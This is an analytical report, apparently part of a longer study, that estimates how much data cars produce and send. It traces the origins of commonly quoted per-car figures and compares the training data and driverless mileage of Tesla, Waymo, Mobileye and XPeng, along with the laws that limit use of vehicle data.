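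According to the 2024 edition, the National Data Administration collected 14,400 valid responses, of which 14,079 came from companies and the rest from government departments, laboratories, scientific data centres, industry associations and data exchanges. The administration divided companies into large, medium, and small or micro, drew a random sample from each group, and used the number of companies in each group to scale up the answers. The report gives no margin of error.

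The rules on who must answer the survey could push the estimate up. Outside the information technology sector, the National Data Administration surveys companies with yearly revenue of at least 100 million yuan that have built their own computing centre, data centre or private cloud storage. These companies probably produce more data than others of similar size. If the administration treats them as representative of all companies in their size group, the national total will be too high. The report doesn't explain whether the weights correct for this.

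The survey is also not fully independent of IDC's approach. It defines data production in almost the same way and also multiplies device counts by data rates, although in China the manufacturers supply the figures. Its main advantage is that it asks organisations how much data they store and how much they use for AI. IDC's free summaries give no figure for data used in AI training.

According to the announcement, China produced about 27.44% of the world's data in 2025. This implies a world total of about 190 ZB, compared with IDC's 218 ZB. The announcement includes no source for the world figure. With IDC's total, China's share would be 24%. The two world totals differ by 27 ZB, which is more than all the original data created in 2025 if one-tenth of data is original, the share IDC gives.

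The survey's storage figures broadly match IDC's. After deletions, China's stored data grew by 0.44 ZB during 2025, equal to 0.8% of the data produced that year.

The survey provides less information about phones and cars. Five telecom groups report the number of connected phones and their mobile traffic, broken down by type of app, with separate figures for navigation and car apps, but the 2024 report and the 2025 announcement omit these figures. The 2024 report gives growth rates for smart devices, but not the underlying amounts of data. Smart-home data grew 51.43%, while connected-vehicle data grew about four percentage points faster than the national total.

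For 2025, the announcement highlights 477.78% growth in data from robots and other AI systems with bodies, and 75% growth in data from the "low-altitude economy", mainly drones. It again gives these rates without amounts, and the first probably reflects a very small starting amount. Transport and logistics added 1.22 ZB, but the announcement doesn't separate recordings made by vehicles from the industry's bookings, parcel tracking and office files.

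China produced 52.26 ZB of data in 2025, an increase of 11.2 ZB over the previous year. Companies produced about 90% of the increase, and households, government and everyone else produced the remaining 1.1 ZB, roughly. Some data about phone users may be counted as company data because app owners store it on company servers. Xinhua's *China's 2025 data production hits 52.26 zettabytes* (2026) attributes 26.92 ZB of the total to system software and AI, so all connected devices in China, including cars, produced at most 25.3 ZB.

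## How much data cars produce and how much they send

China's survey and IDC's model both include cars in broader categories, so an estimate for cars has to start with a single vehicle. Published figures for one car range from 50 megabytes a month to 19 terabytes an hour. Both can be right, because the lower figure covers readings the owner can retrieve, while the higher one covers everything a large set of cameras and other sensors could produce.

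### Where the well-known figures come from

The most quoted figure is 25 gigabytes an hour. McKinsey's article *O que está conduzindo o carro conectado* says a car "processes up to 25 gigabytes of data an hour", but doesn't claim that the car sends this data anywhere. Quartz's sponsored article *Why cars will soon be the most connected devices in our lives* says 25 gigabytes is the amount a connected car "will upload to the cloud every hour". Writers often credit this second version to the Japanese company Hitachi.

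Later versions changed the verb again, and one changed the unit. *Big Data On Wheels*, a short text accompanying a chart, credits McKinsey but uses the verb "create". In 2024 the research firm S&P Global Mobility wrote that a typical connected car can "generate" nearly 25 gigabytes an hour, as quoted in The Autopian's *A 'Connected Car' Can Generate Up To 25 Gigabytes Of Data*. An academic paper by Lu and Shi gives 25 gigabytes per second. It also gives a daily volume of over 11 terabytes, which a car would reach in about seven minutes at that rate.

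Spread over an hour, 25 gigabytes is about 56 megabits per second, a believable rate for traffic between a car's own computers. The Automotive Edge Computing Consortium (AECC), an industry group whose founders include Toyota, Ericsson and Intel, assumes a similar rate in its *General Principles and Vision* (2026). It puts traffic on a car's internal network at 33 megabits per second, or 15 gigabytes an hour.

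Intel's figure of 4 terabytes a day comes from a slide the company presented in 2016. *The Driven Hour* (Obstfeld and Grayson, 2019), by two engineers at the network equipment maker Cisco, explains that the figure described research and development vehicles and that the vast majority of the data never left them.

BMW lists data from its ordinary passenger cars as up to 25 gigabytes an hour and 4 terabytes in eight hours, in a notice that European law requires. These figures conflict, because eight hours at 25 gigabytes an hour is 200 gigabytes, a twentieth of 4 terabytes. BMW may have repeated two familiar figures instead of measuring its own cars.

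IBM's estimate is much lower. Bacco (2015), in *Is your car in the cloud?*, reports it as 1.3 gigabytes per hour of use, without naming an IBM document. She multiplies it by four hours a day and by the 60 million cars that manufacturers build each year to get "312 million gigabytes or 108 exabytes annually". The 312 million gigabytes is a daily total, equal to about 114 exabytes a year. Four hours a day is also far more than the average car is driven. In Megatrends' *Connected Vehicles*, Joe Speed, who then led IBM's work on the internet of things, gives a range of 1 to 5 gigabytes an hour, again for data produced.

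The largest figures describe raw video. Data Center Frontier's *Rolling Zettabytes*, a report on a talk by an AECC board member, puts one camera at about 300 gigabytes an hour for 720p video and 5.4 terabytes for 4K, both at 30 frames per second. With three bytes for each pixel, the lower figure is easy to reproduce:

1,280 × 720 pixels × 3 bytes × 30 frames × 3,600 seconds ≈ 299 GB

The same calculation for 4K video (3,840 × 2,160 pixels) gives 2.7 terabytes, half the published figure of 5.4 terabytes. The published figure would be correct at 60 frames per second.

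### One hour of driving, from sensor to server

Obstfeld and Grayson list typical data rates for the sensors of an automated car. Such a car has 6 to 12 cameras, one to five laser scanners and four to six radars. In megabits per second, each camera produces 500 to 3,500, each laser scanner 20 to 100, and each radar 0.1 to 15. The lowest counts and rates give a total of 1.4 terabytes an hour and the highest give 19, with cameras producing more than 98% of the data in both cases. Lu and Shi also quote 19 terabytes an hour for an automated car. An ordinary car with a single front camera produces much less.

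No car stores this much data for long. The AECC assumes that lossless compression, which preserves every pixel, cuts video to a quarter of its raw size. One 10-megapixel camera would then produce 810 gigabytes an hour instead of 3.24 terabytes. Compression that discards fine detail shrinks video much more. BMW gives 20 to 40 megabits per second for its cameras, or 9 to 18 gigabytes an hour. Raw 720p video takes 664 megabits per second, so BMW's figure must be for compressed video, unless it wrote megabits where it meant megabytes.

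Most of the data then disappears. BMW describes the traffic between its control units as volatile and not designed to be retrievable. Mercedes-Benz's *Data Act Information Notice on Connected Vehicles* (2025) explains that some readings, such as tyre pressure and gear position, go into a circular buffer, where each new value replaces the oldest one. A car can store video the same way, keeping only the most recent stretch in case of an incident. At BMW's camera rates, a one-minute buffer would need 150 to 300 megabytes.

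A trigger (a rule or small model in the car) selects which moments to save and send. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* lists collisions, software failures and service requests as triggers. The video clips Tesla collects of safety events and for "fleet learning" may be several megabytes each. Tesla collects them only in limited scenarios, and owners must opt in to fleet learning. At 20 megabits per second, a 5-megabyte clip would last two seconds, so Tesla's clips must be very short or much more compressed than BMW's figure implies.

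Cars also send routine readings that need no trigger. Hyundai's *Data Act Information Notice* (2025) lists six kinds of status record, each about 10 kilobytes, which newer cars send every minute. They send four larger records, of 200 to 600 kilobytes each, at the end of the drive. If those sizes apply to each transmission and a car sends every kind of record, it sends about 3.6 megabytes during an hour's drive and another 1.7 megabytes at the end.

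| Stage | Size for one hour of driving | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output of all sensors | 1.4 to 19 TB | Calculated from listed sensor rates | Obstfeld and Grayson |
| One 10-megapixel camera, lossless compression | 810 GB | Assumed | AECC |
| Camera video, stronger compression | 9 to 18 GB | Company figure, method not given | BMW |
| Video in a one-minute buffer | 150 to 300 MB at any moment | Buffer length assumed | Calculated from the row above |
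| One triggered clip | Several MB | Company description | Tesla |
| Routine readings sent | About 5 MB | Calculated from company estimates | Hyundai |

Nobody measured these stages on the same car, so dividing one row by another gives only a rough idea of how much data each step removes. Still, even the lowest estimate of raw output is over 250,000 times as large as the routine readings. A car that sent ten 5-megabyte clips in that hour would transmit less than one part in 20,000 of that raw output.

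In the last step, the car uploads the data, usually through a built-in mobile connection, but data for training AI does not need to be sent immediately. The AECC suggests that cars store it for hours, days or weeks, upload it over Wi-Fi or when the mobile network has little traffic, and use an ordinary mobile connection only if a deadline approaches. As with phones, counts of mobile traffic would not include uploads over home Wi-Fi.

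### Cisco's estimate for a typical trip

Obstfeld and Grayson wanted to replace the 4-terabyte claim with a figure closer to ordinary use. They argue that "per day" is a poor unit because a bus may run for most of the day and a private car for less than an hour. They instead use the duty cycle, the time a vehicle is in use within 24 hours. The average American car covers about 11,200 miles a year, or 43 miles a day over 261 working days. They pair that distance with an average daily commute of 53.8 minutes.

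The mileage and driving time don't quite match, because the mileage includes weekend and holiday driving while the time covers only commuting. Together they imply an average speed of 48 miles per hour, so the real driving time is probably longer. The mismatch matters little for the comparison with 4 terabytes, since doubling the time would at most double the data.

One estimate for a 2019 car is 53 megabytes of data per duty cycle, made up of 36 for streamed music, 5 for live navigation and 12 for telemetry, the readings that a car sends to its manufacturer. The average North American smartphone used 286 megabytes a day at the time. The telemetry figure is based on information from two unnamed Japanese carmakers. One collected 10 to 15 megabytes per duty cycle and the other 15 to 20, over a longer driving day of about 90 minutes. Only the telemetry is new data from the car, because the music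 and most of the navigation data are sent to the car.

Their forecast for 2023 is much higher, at about 8.3 gigabytes per duty cycle. Music stays at 37 megabytes, detailed maps add 450, and telemetry rises to 350. The remaining 7.5 gigabytes, or 90% of the total, is for driver assistance, a figure they took from the AECC.

That 7.5 gigabytes is an estimate of the data generated inside the vehicle, not of what the car sends. In a footnote to its 2026 paper, the AECC calculates it from a 100-megabit-per-second internal network, one-third in use, for 30 minutes of driving a day, and it labels the figure a "preliminary assumption". Obstfeld and Grayson therefore treated data generated as data sent, which is what they criticise in the 4-terabyte claim, though on a smaller scale. Without the 7.5 gigabytes, their forecast for 2023 is about 840 megabytes, of which the car sends about 350.

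At 8.3 gigabytes a day, a car would use about 250 gigabytes a month. Viodi's *300 Gbytes of Data Per Month Per Car* (2015) reports an older Cisco projection close to that figure for roads full of connected and autonomous vehicles. One of the Japanese carmakers expected its telemetry to reach 300 to 350 megabytes per duty cycle in 2022, and 35 to 65 gigabytes in its second generation of connected cars.

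### Traffic from real cars

Researchers at the American operator AT&T followed a random sample of one million cars from a single manufacturer on a working mobile network for 90 days in 2017 (Andrade, Byers and colleagues, 2017, *Connected cars in cellular network*). The cars made over 1.1 billion radio connections, or about 12 per car per day. On an average day, 76% of the cars appeared on the network.

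The study's records contain the time, length and place of each connection but no data volumes, so they don't show how much data cars send. The average car was connected, and so able to send data, for about 1.9 hours a day, or one hour if the researchers counted at most ten minutes of each connection. They preferred the lower figure because some modems fail to disconnect properly. Cars from this manufacturer could normally connect only with the engine running, and many connected when the network was already busy.

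Andrade and colleagues also ran a test in which one device in each of two radio cells downloaded data continuously and used nearly all the available capacity for four hours. They had software updates in mind, but long uploads would compete for capacity too. To upload 25 gigabytes an hour, each moving car would need to send 56 megabits per second continuously, often while sharing a cell with many other cars.

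BMW (2026) told the transport committee of the German parliament that more than 20 million cars are connected to its servers, which handle more than 12 billion requests and 145 terabytes of data a day. That is about 7 megabytes per car per day. PYMNTS's *BMW’s AI Runs 16 Billion Daily Requests and 600 Use Cases* gives higher totals from Amazon's cloud business: 24.5 million cars, 16.6 billion requests and 184 terabytes. The average is similar, at 7.5 megabytes per car.

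Other carmakers publish estimates because the EU's Data Act requires them to tell customers how much data a connected product generates. Mercedes-Benz gives an average of 50 megabytes a month, based on an analysis of its fleet and typical driving in Germany. BYD's *Data Act Notice* estimates 106 to 211 megabytes a month, of which signals from control units and sensors make up 100 to 150. These estimates equal less than 2 megabytes a day for Mercedes-Benz and 3.5 to 7 for BYD.

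Two other disclosures are less useful. Ford says the volume "may be up to 1 GB" but doesn't give a period, and Volkswagen's *Connected Products* says the company cannot specify a precise volume for its connected services.

The published estimates probably leave out some of what cars send. Mercedes-Benz counts only data that is "designed to be retrievable". The Data Act also doesn't cover data produced by complex processing, such as the objects a driver-assistance system has recognised, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Navigating the Data Act*. A carmaker could therefore collect video for training and leave it out of the estimate. BMW's fleet totals don't have this problem, since they describe traffic through its servers. However, BMW doesn't separate the data cars send from the data they receive, or state whether the totals include software updates. If much of the traffic goes to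 the cars, the average car sends less than 7 megabytes a day.

### How many cars are connected

In a newer paper, the AECC expects more than 600 million connected vehicles worldwide in the "2030 timeframe", citing the mobile operators' association GSMA and market researchers. AECC's *General Principle and Vision* (2018) forecast about 100 million for 2025. Both figures are forecasts, made more than seven years apart, so the 43% annual growth they imply from 2025 to 2030 is not a measured rate. The newer paper still uses 100 million cars for its own data calculations.

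BMW's fleet gives a firmer but narrower growth rate. In 2022, BMW had about 20 million connected cars, which sent around ten billion requests a day. The fleet later grew 22%, to 24.5 million cars, and daily requests grew 66%. The average therefore rose from about 500 requests per car a day to nearly 680. The number of requests measures how often cars contact the server, not how many bytes they transfer, and one software download can contain more data than many thousands of status checks.

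### Could cars be sending 25 gigabytes an hour?

Half the AECC's forecast for 2030 is a reasonable round number for a test of the present, since the true count is uncertain. If 300 million cars each drove for an hour a day and sent everything, the monthly traffic would be

25 GB × 30 hours × 300 million cars = 225 EB

That is almost as much as the 229 EB a month that Ericsson estimates for all the world's mobile networks, and about ten times the total uplink. Using Cisco's 53.8 minutes on working days only would lower the result to 146 EB, still more than six times the uplink. Using the AECC's 600 million cars instead would give 450 EB.

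Uploads over home Wi-Fi can't account for the difference. The 225 EB from cars would be 39% of Ericsson's figure of 583 EB a month for fixed and mobile networks combined, and operators could hardly overlook uploads on that scale.

Checking one fleet avoids relying on the uncertain number of cars worldwide. If BMW's 24.5 million cars each sent 25 gigabytes a day, BMW's servers would receive 612 petabytes a day. They handle 184 terabytes a day, less than a three-thousandth of that. The figure of 25 gigabytes an hour may fairly describe the data a car processes, but it is far too high for the data a car sends.

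### The forecast of 10 exabytes a month

The AECC has published forecasts for car data since it began. Autocar Pro's *Toyota, Denso, Ericsson and Intel in new Automotive Edge Computing Consortium* (2017) reports the original estimate that traffic between vehicles and the cloud would reach 10 exabytes a month around 2025, about 10,000 times the 2017 volume. This implies a 2017 volume of about 1 petabyte a month.

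By December 2018 the AECC had two forecasts for 2025. One assumed 100 million cars each sending 1 gigabyte a month, for a total of 100 petabytes a month. The other, which the AECC called its own estimate, was 1 to 10 exabytes a month, or 10 to 100 gigabytes per car. *Driving Data to Deliver*, an AECC blog post by Murata, Boberg and Berg, explains that the 1-gigabyte assumption was deliberately conservative because it allowed only for services that planned networks and business models could support. The post describes the higher range as more realistic.

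So far, the conservative forecast looks much more accurate. BMW's average of 7.5 megabytes a day is about 225 megabytes a month. If every connected car matched that, the total would be 68 petabytes a month for 300 million cars and 135 petabytes for 600 million. Reaching 10 exabytes would take 44 billion cars. BMW may not be typical, and its figure probably excludes video that passengers stream through a car's Wi-Fi hotspot. But with 300 million cars, even the lower end of the AECC's range, 1 exabyte, would require 3.3 gigabytes per car per month, about 15 times BMW's average.

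Later AECC papers raised the numbers by changing what they count. AECC's *Coordinating the Connected Car and Network Edge* (2022) estimates that 31 million cars with front cameras, sold in Western markets in 2025, would generate up to 10 exabytes per day for computers outside the car to process. That is about 320 gigabytes per car per day, close to an hour of raw 720p video. The earlier figure for 2025 was also 10 exabytes, but per month, so the later one is about 30 times larger.

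The 2026 edition of *General Principles and Vision* goes further, stating that product improvement will require 1 to 2 terabytes of raw data per car each day. It gives an example of 18 million cars, a plausible number for one manufacturer in one region. At 1 terabyte per car, "18 exabytes of vehicle data will come to the cloud every day", or 540 exabytes a month, which is more than twice the traffic of all the world's mobile networks combined. Two months later, *AECC Proposes Data-First Architecture to Manage Auto Data Volume* (2026) reported a new AECC paper in which the data "can reach tens of gigabytes per vehicle each day".

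The AECC, whose members include companies that sell networks and computing, uses these totals in its papers to argue that the industry needs new infrastructure. Its warning could still usefully describe what would happen if carmakers tried to collect everything, but it is a poor forecast of what they will collect, because they have to pay for transmission and storage and can choose to send less.

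The assumption about video has the same weakness. According to Data Center Frontier, the AECC estimated that autonomous cars would upload about 30% of their video to improve models, and another 2% as a record of accidents and other incidents. For one raw 720p camera, 30% is 90 gigabytes an hour, or 2.7 terabytes a month if the car is driven an hour a day. Fewer than four million such cars would upload the whole 10 EB a month.

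The AECC's own 2026 table implies a far smaller share. In it, 100 million cars with one 10-megapixel camera each generate about 1,215 EB of video a month after lossless compression. The target for data sent is 1 to 10 EB a month, including maps and other signals, and the AECC adds that cost might limit this. Cars would therefore upload at most 0.8% of their video. Even that looks high for ordinary cars today, since 10 EB a month is over 3 gigabytes per car per day, more than 400 times the average traffic of a connected BMW.

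## What carmakers and robotaxi companies report about their training data

Companies that build self-driving software collect video from cars and report the amounts in years, miles, clips and bytes. Most of these figures describe how much driving a company could draw on for training, rather than how much it used.

### Tesla's 500 years of driving

Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, a talk by the head of Tesla's AI team, explained that the team refines "500 years of driving" down to the essential part, because the whole is more than Tesla could ever store. He didn't mention a period in the talk, but people usually quote the figure as 500 years a day, and the arithmetic supports them:

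500 years × 365.25 days × 24 hours ≈ 4.4 million hours

Tesla had delivered 8.5 million cars by then, so the 500 years of driving a day averages about 31 minutes per car, which is an ordinary amount. The figure is therefore roughly all the driving that Tesla owners do, or what the fleet can provide before any selection. Keeping all of it would take 40 to 80 petabytes a day, at BMW's figure of 9 to 18 gigabytes an hour for camera video.

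Tesla also publishes the distance owners cover with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which drives the car while a human watches and stays responsible. Quartz's *Tesla’s record quarter comes with a cost* reported more than six billion miles in October 2025. By February 2026 the total was 8.2 billion, including over 3 billion in cities, according to Finviz (2026). It passed 10 billion in early May, according to the Chinese car site 新浪汽车's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑* (2026). The latest figure, for November 2026, is 27.5 billion kilometres, or about 17 billion miles, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里* (2026).

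The November statement uses a Chinese term for driver assistance that could include simpler systems than FSD, but the pace suggests that it continues the same series. About 7 billion miles in six months is 38 million miles a day, compared with 29 million in late April. The 38 million works out to roughly 25 miles a day per active subscription.

FSD mileage excludes manual driving, which makes up most of the driving in Tesla's cars. At an average of 30 miles per hour, 4.4 million hours of driving a day comes to about 130 million miles, roughly nine times the distance FSD covered daily at the start of 2026.

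Tesla's deliveries passed 10 million in the third quarter of 2026, and active FSD subscriptions reached 1.74 million, 67% more than a year earlier, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026). Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) defines the delivery count as all new vehicles delivered, plus driverless taxis in commercial service, so the 10 million includes cars that owners have since scrapped. That count rose 21% in the year to June, while cumulative FSD miles nearly tripled between October 2025 and November 2026, so growth in the number of cars would have been a poor guide to growth in even FSD driving.

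### How Tesla picks out rare events

Elluswamy described several ways to find useful moments. Engineers can write an explicit trigger, such as one that fires when a driver brakes hard, or train a small neural network to recognise a particular scene. They can also compare the driving model's predictions with what then happened, since a large mismatch points to a situation the model doesn't yet predict well. These methods also work during manual driving, which is where his examples of rare scenes came from.

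Selecting training data carefully matters because the model takes in far more data than it outputs. Tesla's cars have seven or eight cameras, each recording 5-megapixel video. Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of this video amounts to about two billion tokens, from which the model must produce just two, the next steering and acceleration commands. With that much input, a model can easily learn coincidental patterns. A few clips of a rare hazard might correct them, but another thousand hours of empty motorway would do little to help.

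In one of Elluswamy's examples, a car ahead began to spin on a motorway, and the Tesla braked before the other car hit the barrier and bounced back into the Tesla's lane. He attributes this to training on rare events. The clip shows that the system can react this way, but Tesla chose it, so it isn't evidence of how often the system does so.

Tesla also selects driving for its test set, which it balances because a random sample from the fleet would be mostly "boring highway driving". It can be less selective when training its simulator, which generates the video that would follow from a given action. Almost any driving is useful for this, including bad driving. Tesla may therefore be able to use more of its routine footage than its search for rare events suggests.

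Elluswamy gave no figure for the share of driving that Tesla uploads or trains on. If each of the 8.5 million cars sent one 30-second clip daily, Tesla would receive about 71,000 hours of driving a day, or 1.6% of the total. The true share could be much lower, since Tesla collects these clips only from owners who opt in.

At a conference in June 2021, Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, described a finished dataset of one million ten-second video clips, chosen with 221 triggers and taking up 1.5 petabytes. The clips total under 2,800 hours, which Tesla's 2025 fleet would drive in less than a minute. Tesla built the dataset to teach its software to judge depth and speed from cameras alone. Tesla's later models, which turn video directly into driving commands, have probably needed much more data.

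### Collections at Mobileye, XPeng and Waymo

In 2022, Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems for many car brands, said its database held 200 petabytes of data, in 16 million one-minute clips gathered over 25 years. The clips add up to about 267,000 hours of driving, which Tesla owners together drive in about an hour and a half.

According to the same announcement, Mobileye processes 100 petabytes of data covering 500,000 hours of driving each month, nearly twice the hours in the database. It may process many clips more than once or count footage it doesn't keep. Neither total is a count of training data, and the two probably cover different recordings or formats, since the stored data averages 750 gigabytes per hour and the processed data 200.

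Mobileye also selects data after storing it, whereas Tesla's triggers do much of the selection in the car. Mobileye's engineers can search the database in ordinary language for something like a tractor covered in snow. Searching this way lets a company look for events that nobody thought to write a trigger for, provided it kept the recording. More than 2,500 people helped to label Mobileye's footage.

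At a briefing in Hong Kong in April 2025, the Chinese carmaker XPeng reported training its large driving model on more than 20 million 30-second clips, and planned to reach 200 million that year. Twenty million clips amount to about 167,000 hours, which is within a factor of three of both Mobileye's 267,000 hours and the 447,000 hours in the Waymo dataset described in the opening section. Tesla's 4.4 million hours a day is far larger because it counts driving at an earlier stage.

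Waymo runs its own taxis, so it doesn't depend on customers agreeing to share video. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model called the Critic, which reviews recorded trips and flags poor driving. Waymo then generates a better response to the same event and trains on it. It tests the improved software in a simulator and reviews its safety before releasing it to the taxis. Some of Waymo's training data therefore consists of corrected versions of recorded events, which a count of miles or sensor output would miss.

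Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds the mileage in those recordings. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) refers to running the whole cycle across "exabytes of data" but gives no exact amount. If that means two or three exabytes, it would be 90 to 140 gigabytes per hour over the 271 million driverless miles Waymo had reported by June 2026, assuming the 12.5 miles per hour average speed in its research dataset. That is a tenth or less of the lowest estimate for the raw output of an automated car's sensors, so Waymo would have to be compressing or discarding most of what its sensors produce.

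### Miles with nobody at the wheel

Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The mileages for Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta add up to that total, so the total leaves out any driving in newer markets such as San Diego and Tampa. According to Waymo (2026), the total was just over 220 million three months earlier, so it grew by about 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter. FutureSearch puts the rate at 6 million a week by late November. Part of that increase may come from counting more cities.

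Waymo had a small fleet of about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026) in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, adds a reported target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. In California, nearly half of Waymo's miles carry no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The cars still record the road on those miles, so counting paid rides would understate how much they drive and record.

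Tesla's driverless service is much newer. It had covered 380,000 miles by late July 2026, according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026), and a million by early September, according to *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026). At the end of September the total was about 2 million miles (nearly 3.2 million kilometres).

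On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that Tesla didn't make clear whether the total included trips with a human supervisor. Tesla's Chinese statement, carried in 每日经济新闻's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务累计里程已超1000万英里* (2026), describes all the miles as driverless.

The growth rate makes that believable. Tesla's total doubled in roughly the four weeks to the end of September, growing about 20% a week. At that rate, it would rise from 2 million miles to about 10 million in another nine weeks, with around 1.6 million driven in the final week. Kothari cites a crowd-sourced count of just over 1,300 vehicles, which would mean about 1,250 miles per vehicle that week. Waymo's cars average about 1,500 miles a week, if 4,000 of them drive 6 million miles a week.

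| Company and date | Reported figure | What it leaves out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, October 2025 | 500 years of driving, usually quoted as per day | How much Tesla saves or trains on | Elluswamy |
| Tesla, November 2026 | About 17 billion miles with driver assistance | Manual driving, and how much Tesla records | 新浪汽车 |
| Tesla, September 2026 | About 2 million driverless miles | Supervised taxi trips | 苏 |
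| Mobileye, 2022 | 200 PB in 16 million clips | How much it trains on | Mobileye |
| XPeng, April 2025 | Over 20 million training clips | How it chose them | XPeng |
| Waymo, June 2026 | 271.3 million driverless miles | Cities outside five areas, and how much it trains on | Waymo |

### Why more driving hasn't put Tesla ahead

Tesla has delivered about 2,500 cars for every taxi in Waymo's fleet. At an average of 12.5 miles per hour, Waymo's driverless miles to June took about 22 million hours. Tesla owners drive that many hours in five days. Yet Waymo's driverless total in June was more than 130 times the total Tesla reached three months later. If the amount of available driving decided who could remove the driver, Tesla should have done so first and on a larger scale. Tesla has since narrowed the gap, but if Waymo drove 4 to 6 million miles a week after June, its total at the start of December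 was still 35 to 40 times Tesla's.

The amount of driving is not decisive by itself, but the comparison can't show how much it helps because the two companies differ in many other ways.

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), long before Tesla started carrying robotaxi passengers, with human supervision, in June 2025. Waymo's cars also get more information from each mile than Tesla's. They combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance by laser, and carry detailed maps of the streets they serve. Tesla's driving model relies mainly on cameras. A camera-only model has to learn to judge distances that lidar measures directly, so it may need more driving to reach the same standard.

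The companies also set themselves different tasks. Waymo adds cities one at a time with vehicles it controls, and a separate safety system checks each planned movement. Tesla wants one model to work in millions of customer-owned cars. That is harder, so Tesla could have better data than Waymo and still launch later. Caution may also have delayed Tesla. Musk has told investors that the need to avoid injuring anyone limits how fast the robotaxi service can grow.

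In its tenth lesson, Waymo argues that neither simulation nor supervised driving can replace miles in which the software is solely responsible, because a human may intervene before a problem develops. Electrek reads this as aimed at Tesla. The argument is plausible, but Waymo has an obvious interest in making it because it has far more driverless miles than Tesla. Supervised driving has its own advantage, since a driver who takes over often marks the exact moment the software went wrong. Waymo's post offers no experiment comparing what a model learns from a supervised mile with what it learns from a driverless one.

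Driverless miles are also evidence of safety, even if no one trains on them. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average driver would have about 1.2 injury crashes in 380,000 miles, with about a 29% chance of having none. Tesla's report of "zero notable incidents" over its first 380,000 driverless miles is therefore weak evidence of safety. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77 across its cities, and has driven far enough for the difference to be statistically significant. Even billions of supervised miles can't supply this evidence, because they measure the software and the driver together.

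The size of Tesla's fleet could still become an advantage. Musk had said that safe unsupervised driving would require about 10 billion miles of real-world data. Tesla passed that mark in May 2026, and its driverless mileage rose sharply over the following months. The timing is consistent with his estimate, but the increase could also reflect other changes. Tesla more than doubled its computing capacity in Texas in the first half of the year and began running its purpose-built Cybercab as a taxi in September. Customers' cars also remained unable to drive themselves unsupervised after Tesla passed the mark. In October, 苏 reported that Elluswamy expected the first of them to join the robotaxi fleet around the second quarter of 2027, once they were connected to the system Tesla uses to manage the fleet and restrict where it drives. If they then work in many cities at a crash rate close to Waymo's,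 the evidence that fleet size matters will be much stronger.

### Laws that limit the use of vehicle data

A company may not be allowed to use all the data its cars can send. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused General Motors and its OnStar service of collecting drivers' precise locations and driving behaviour, sometimes every three seconds, and selling the data without properly informed consent. Some of it reached insurers through consumer reporting agencies. Under a settlement the FTC finalised in January 2026, GM may not give location and driving-behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, it must also let drivers have their data deleted and get their express consent before collecting, using or sharing data from their cars, with exceptions such as emergencies.

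The order binds only GM and doesn't forbid training AI. It reduces the amount of usable data mainly by requiring consent, because a driver who refuses removes all of their car's data, including any rare events the car encounters. If certain kinds of driver refuse more often, the remaining data will also be less representative.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, could increase the number of organisations that can use data from connected cars. It lets a car's user obtain the data that the manufacturer can readily retrieve, or have it sent to another company. Since 12 September 2026, new models have also had to be designed to make such data accessible to the user, directly where relevant and technically feasible. A manufacturer needs a contract with the user to use even the non-personal data.

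The Act probably helps only a little with training driving models. It doesn't require carmakers to keep sensor data they would otherwise discard. A company that receives data under the Act can't use it to build a competing connected product, and the largest platform companies, including Waymo's owner Alphabet, can't receive data under these rules. A repair firm could use battery readings to train a model that predicts faults, but a rival carmaker couldn't use the Act to copy Tesla's video collection.

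China's rules limit where companies can use the data. Since October 2021, companies have had to store "important" car data in China and pass a government security assessment before exporting it. The category includes video from outside the car that shows faces or number plates, as much driving footage does. Guidance issued in 2026 gives more detail on which exports need an assessment.

Government restrictions can split a global fleet's data into separate collections. In January 2025 Musk told investors that China wouldn't let Tesla send training video abroad, and that the US government wouldn't let it train in China. Tesla instead used publicly available internet videos of Chinese streets. XPeng can train in China on footage from Chinese roads, but it would need approval to send that footage to a foreign laboratory. Tesla's 10 million deliveries include its cars in China, so not all of those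 cars can supply driving data for a training run in Texas.

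## How data from phones gets into AI training

Data from phones reaches AI developers by several routes because phones run apps from many companies, whereas a carmaker decides which recordings its cars send back. What leaves the phone ranges from whole videos to a single randomised answer.

### Photos, videos and posts that people publish

When someone publishes a video, the phone uploads one compressed copy to a platform. The platform may train its own models on the video or license it to an AI developer, and other developers may collect it from the public web. These later steps happen between servers, so they add nothing to the phone's traffic.

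From 27 May 2025, Meta planned to train AI on European users' public Facebook and Instagram posts. PPC Land reports that a German consumer association went to court because Meta hadn't asked those users for consent. The court refused to stop the training.

It is hard to measure how much phone data reaches developers by this route. A developer's video collection may mix phone footage with films, screen recordings and footage from other cameras, and a clip copied from a platform often no longer identifies the device that recorded it. The stock of public text and video sets an upper limit, but much of it never came from a phone.

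Developers may also use only a small part of the data they can get. *HumanScale* (2026), a study of video for training robots, notes that first-person footage from the web costs nothing to record. The study used 5,000 hours (0.5%) of a collection of one million hours of human activity.

### Conversations with AI apps

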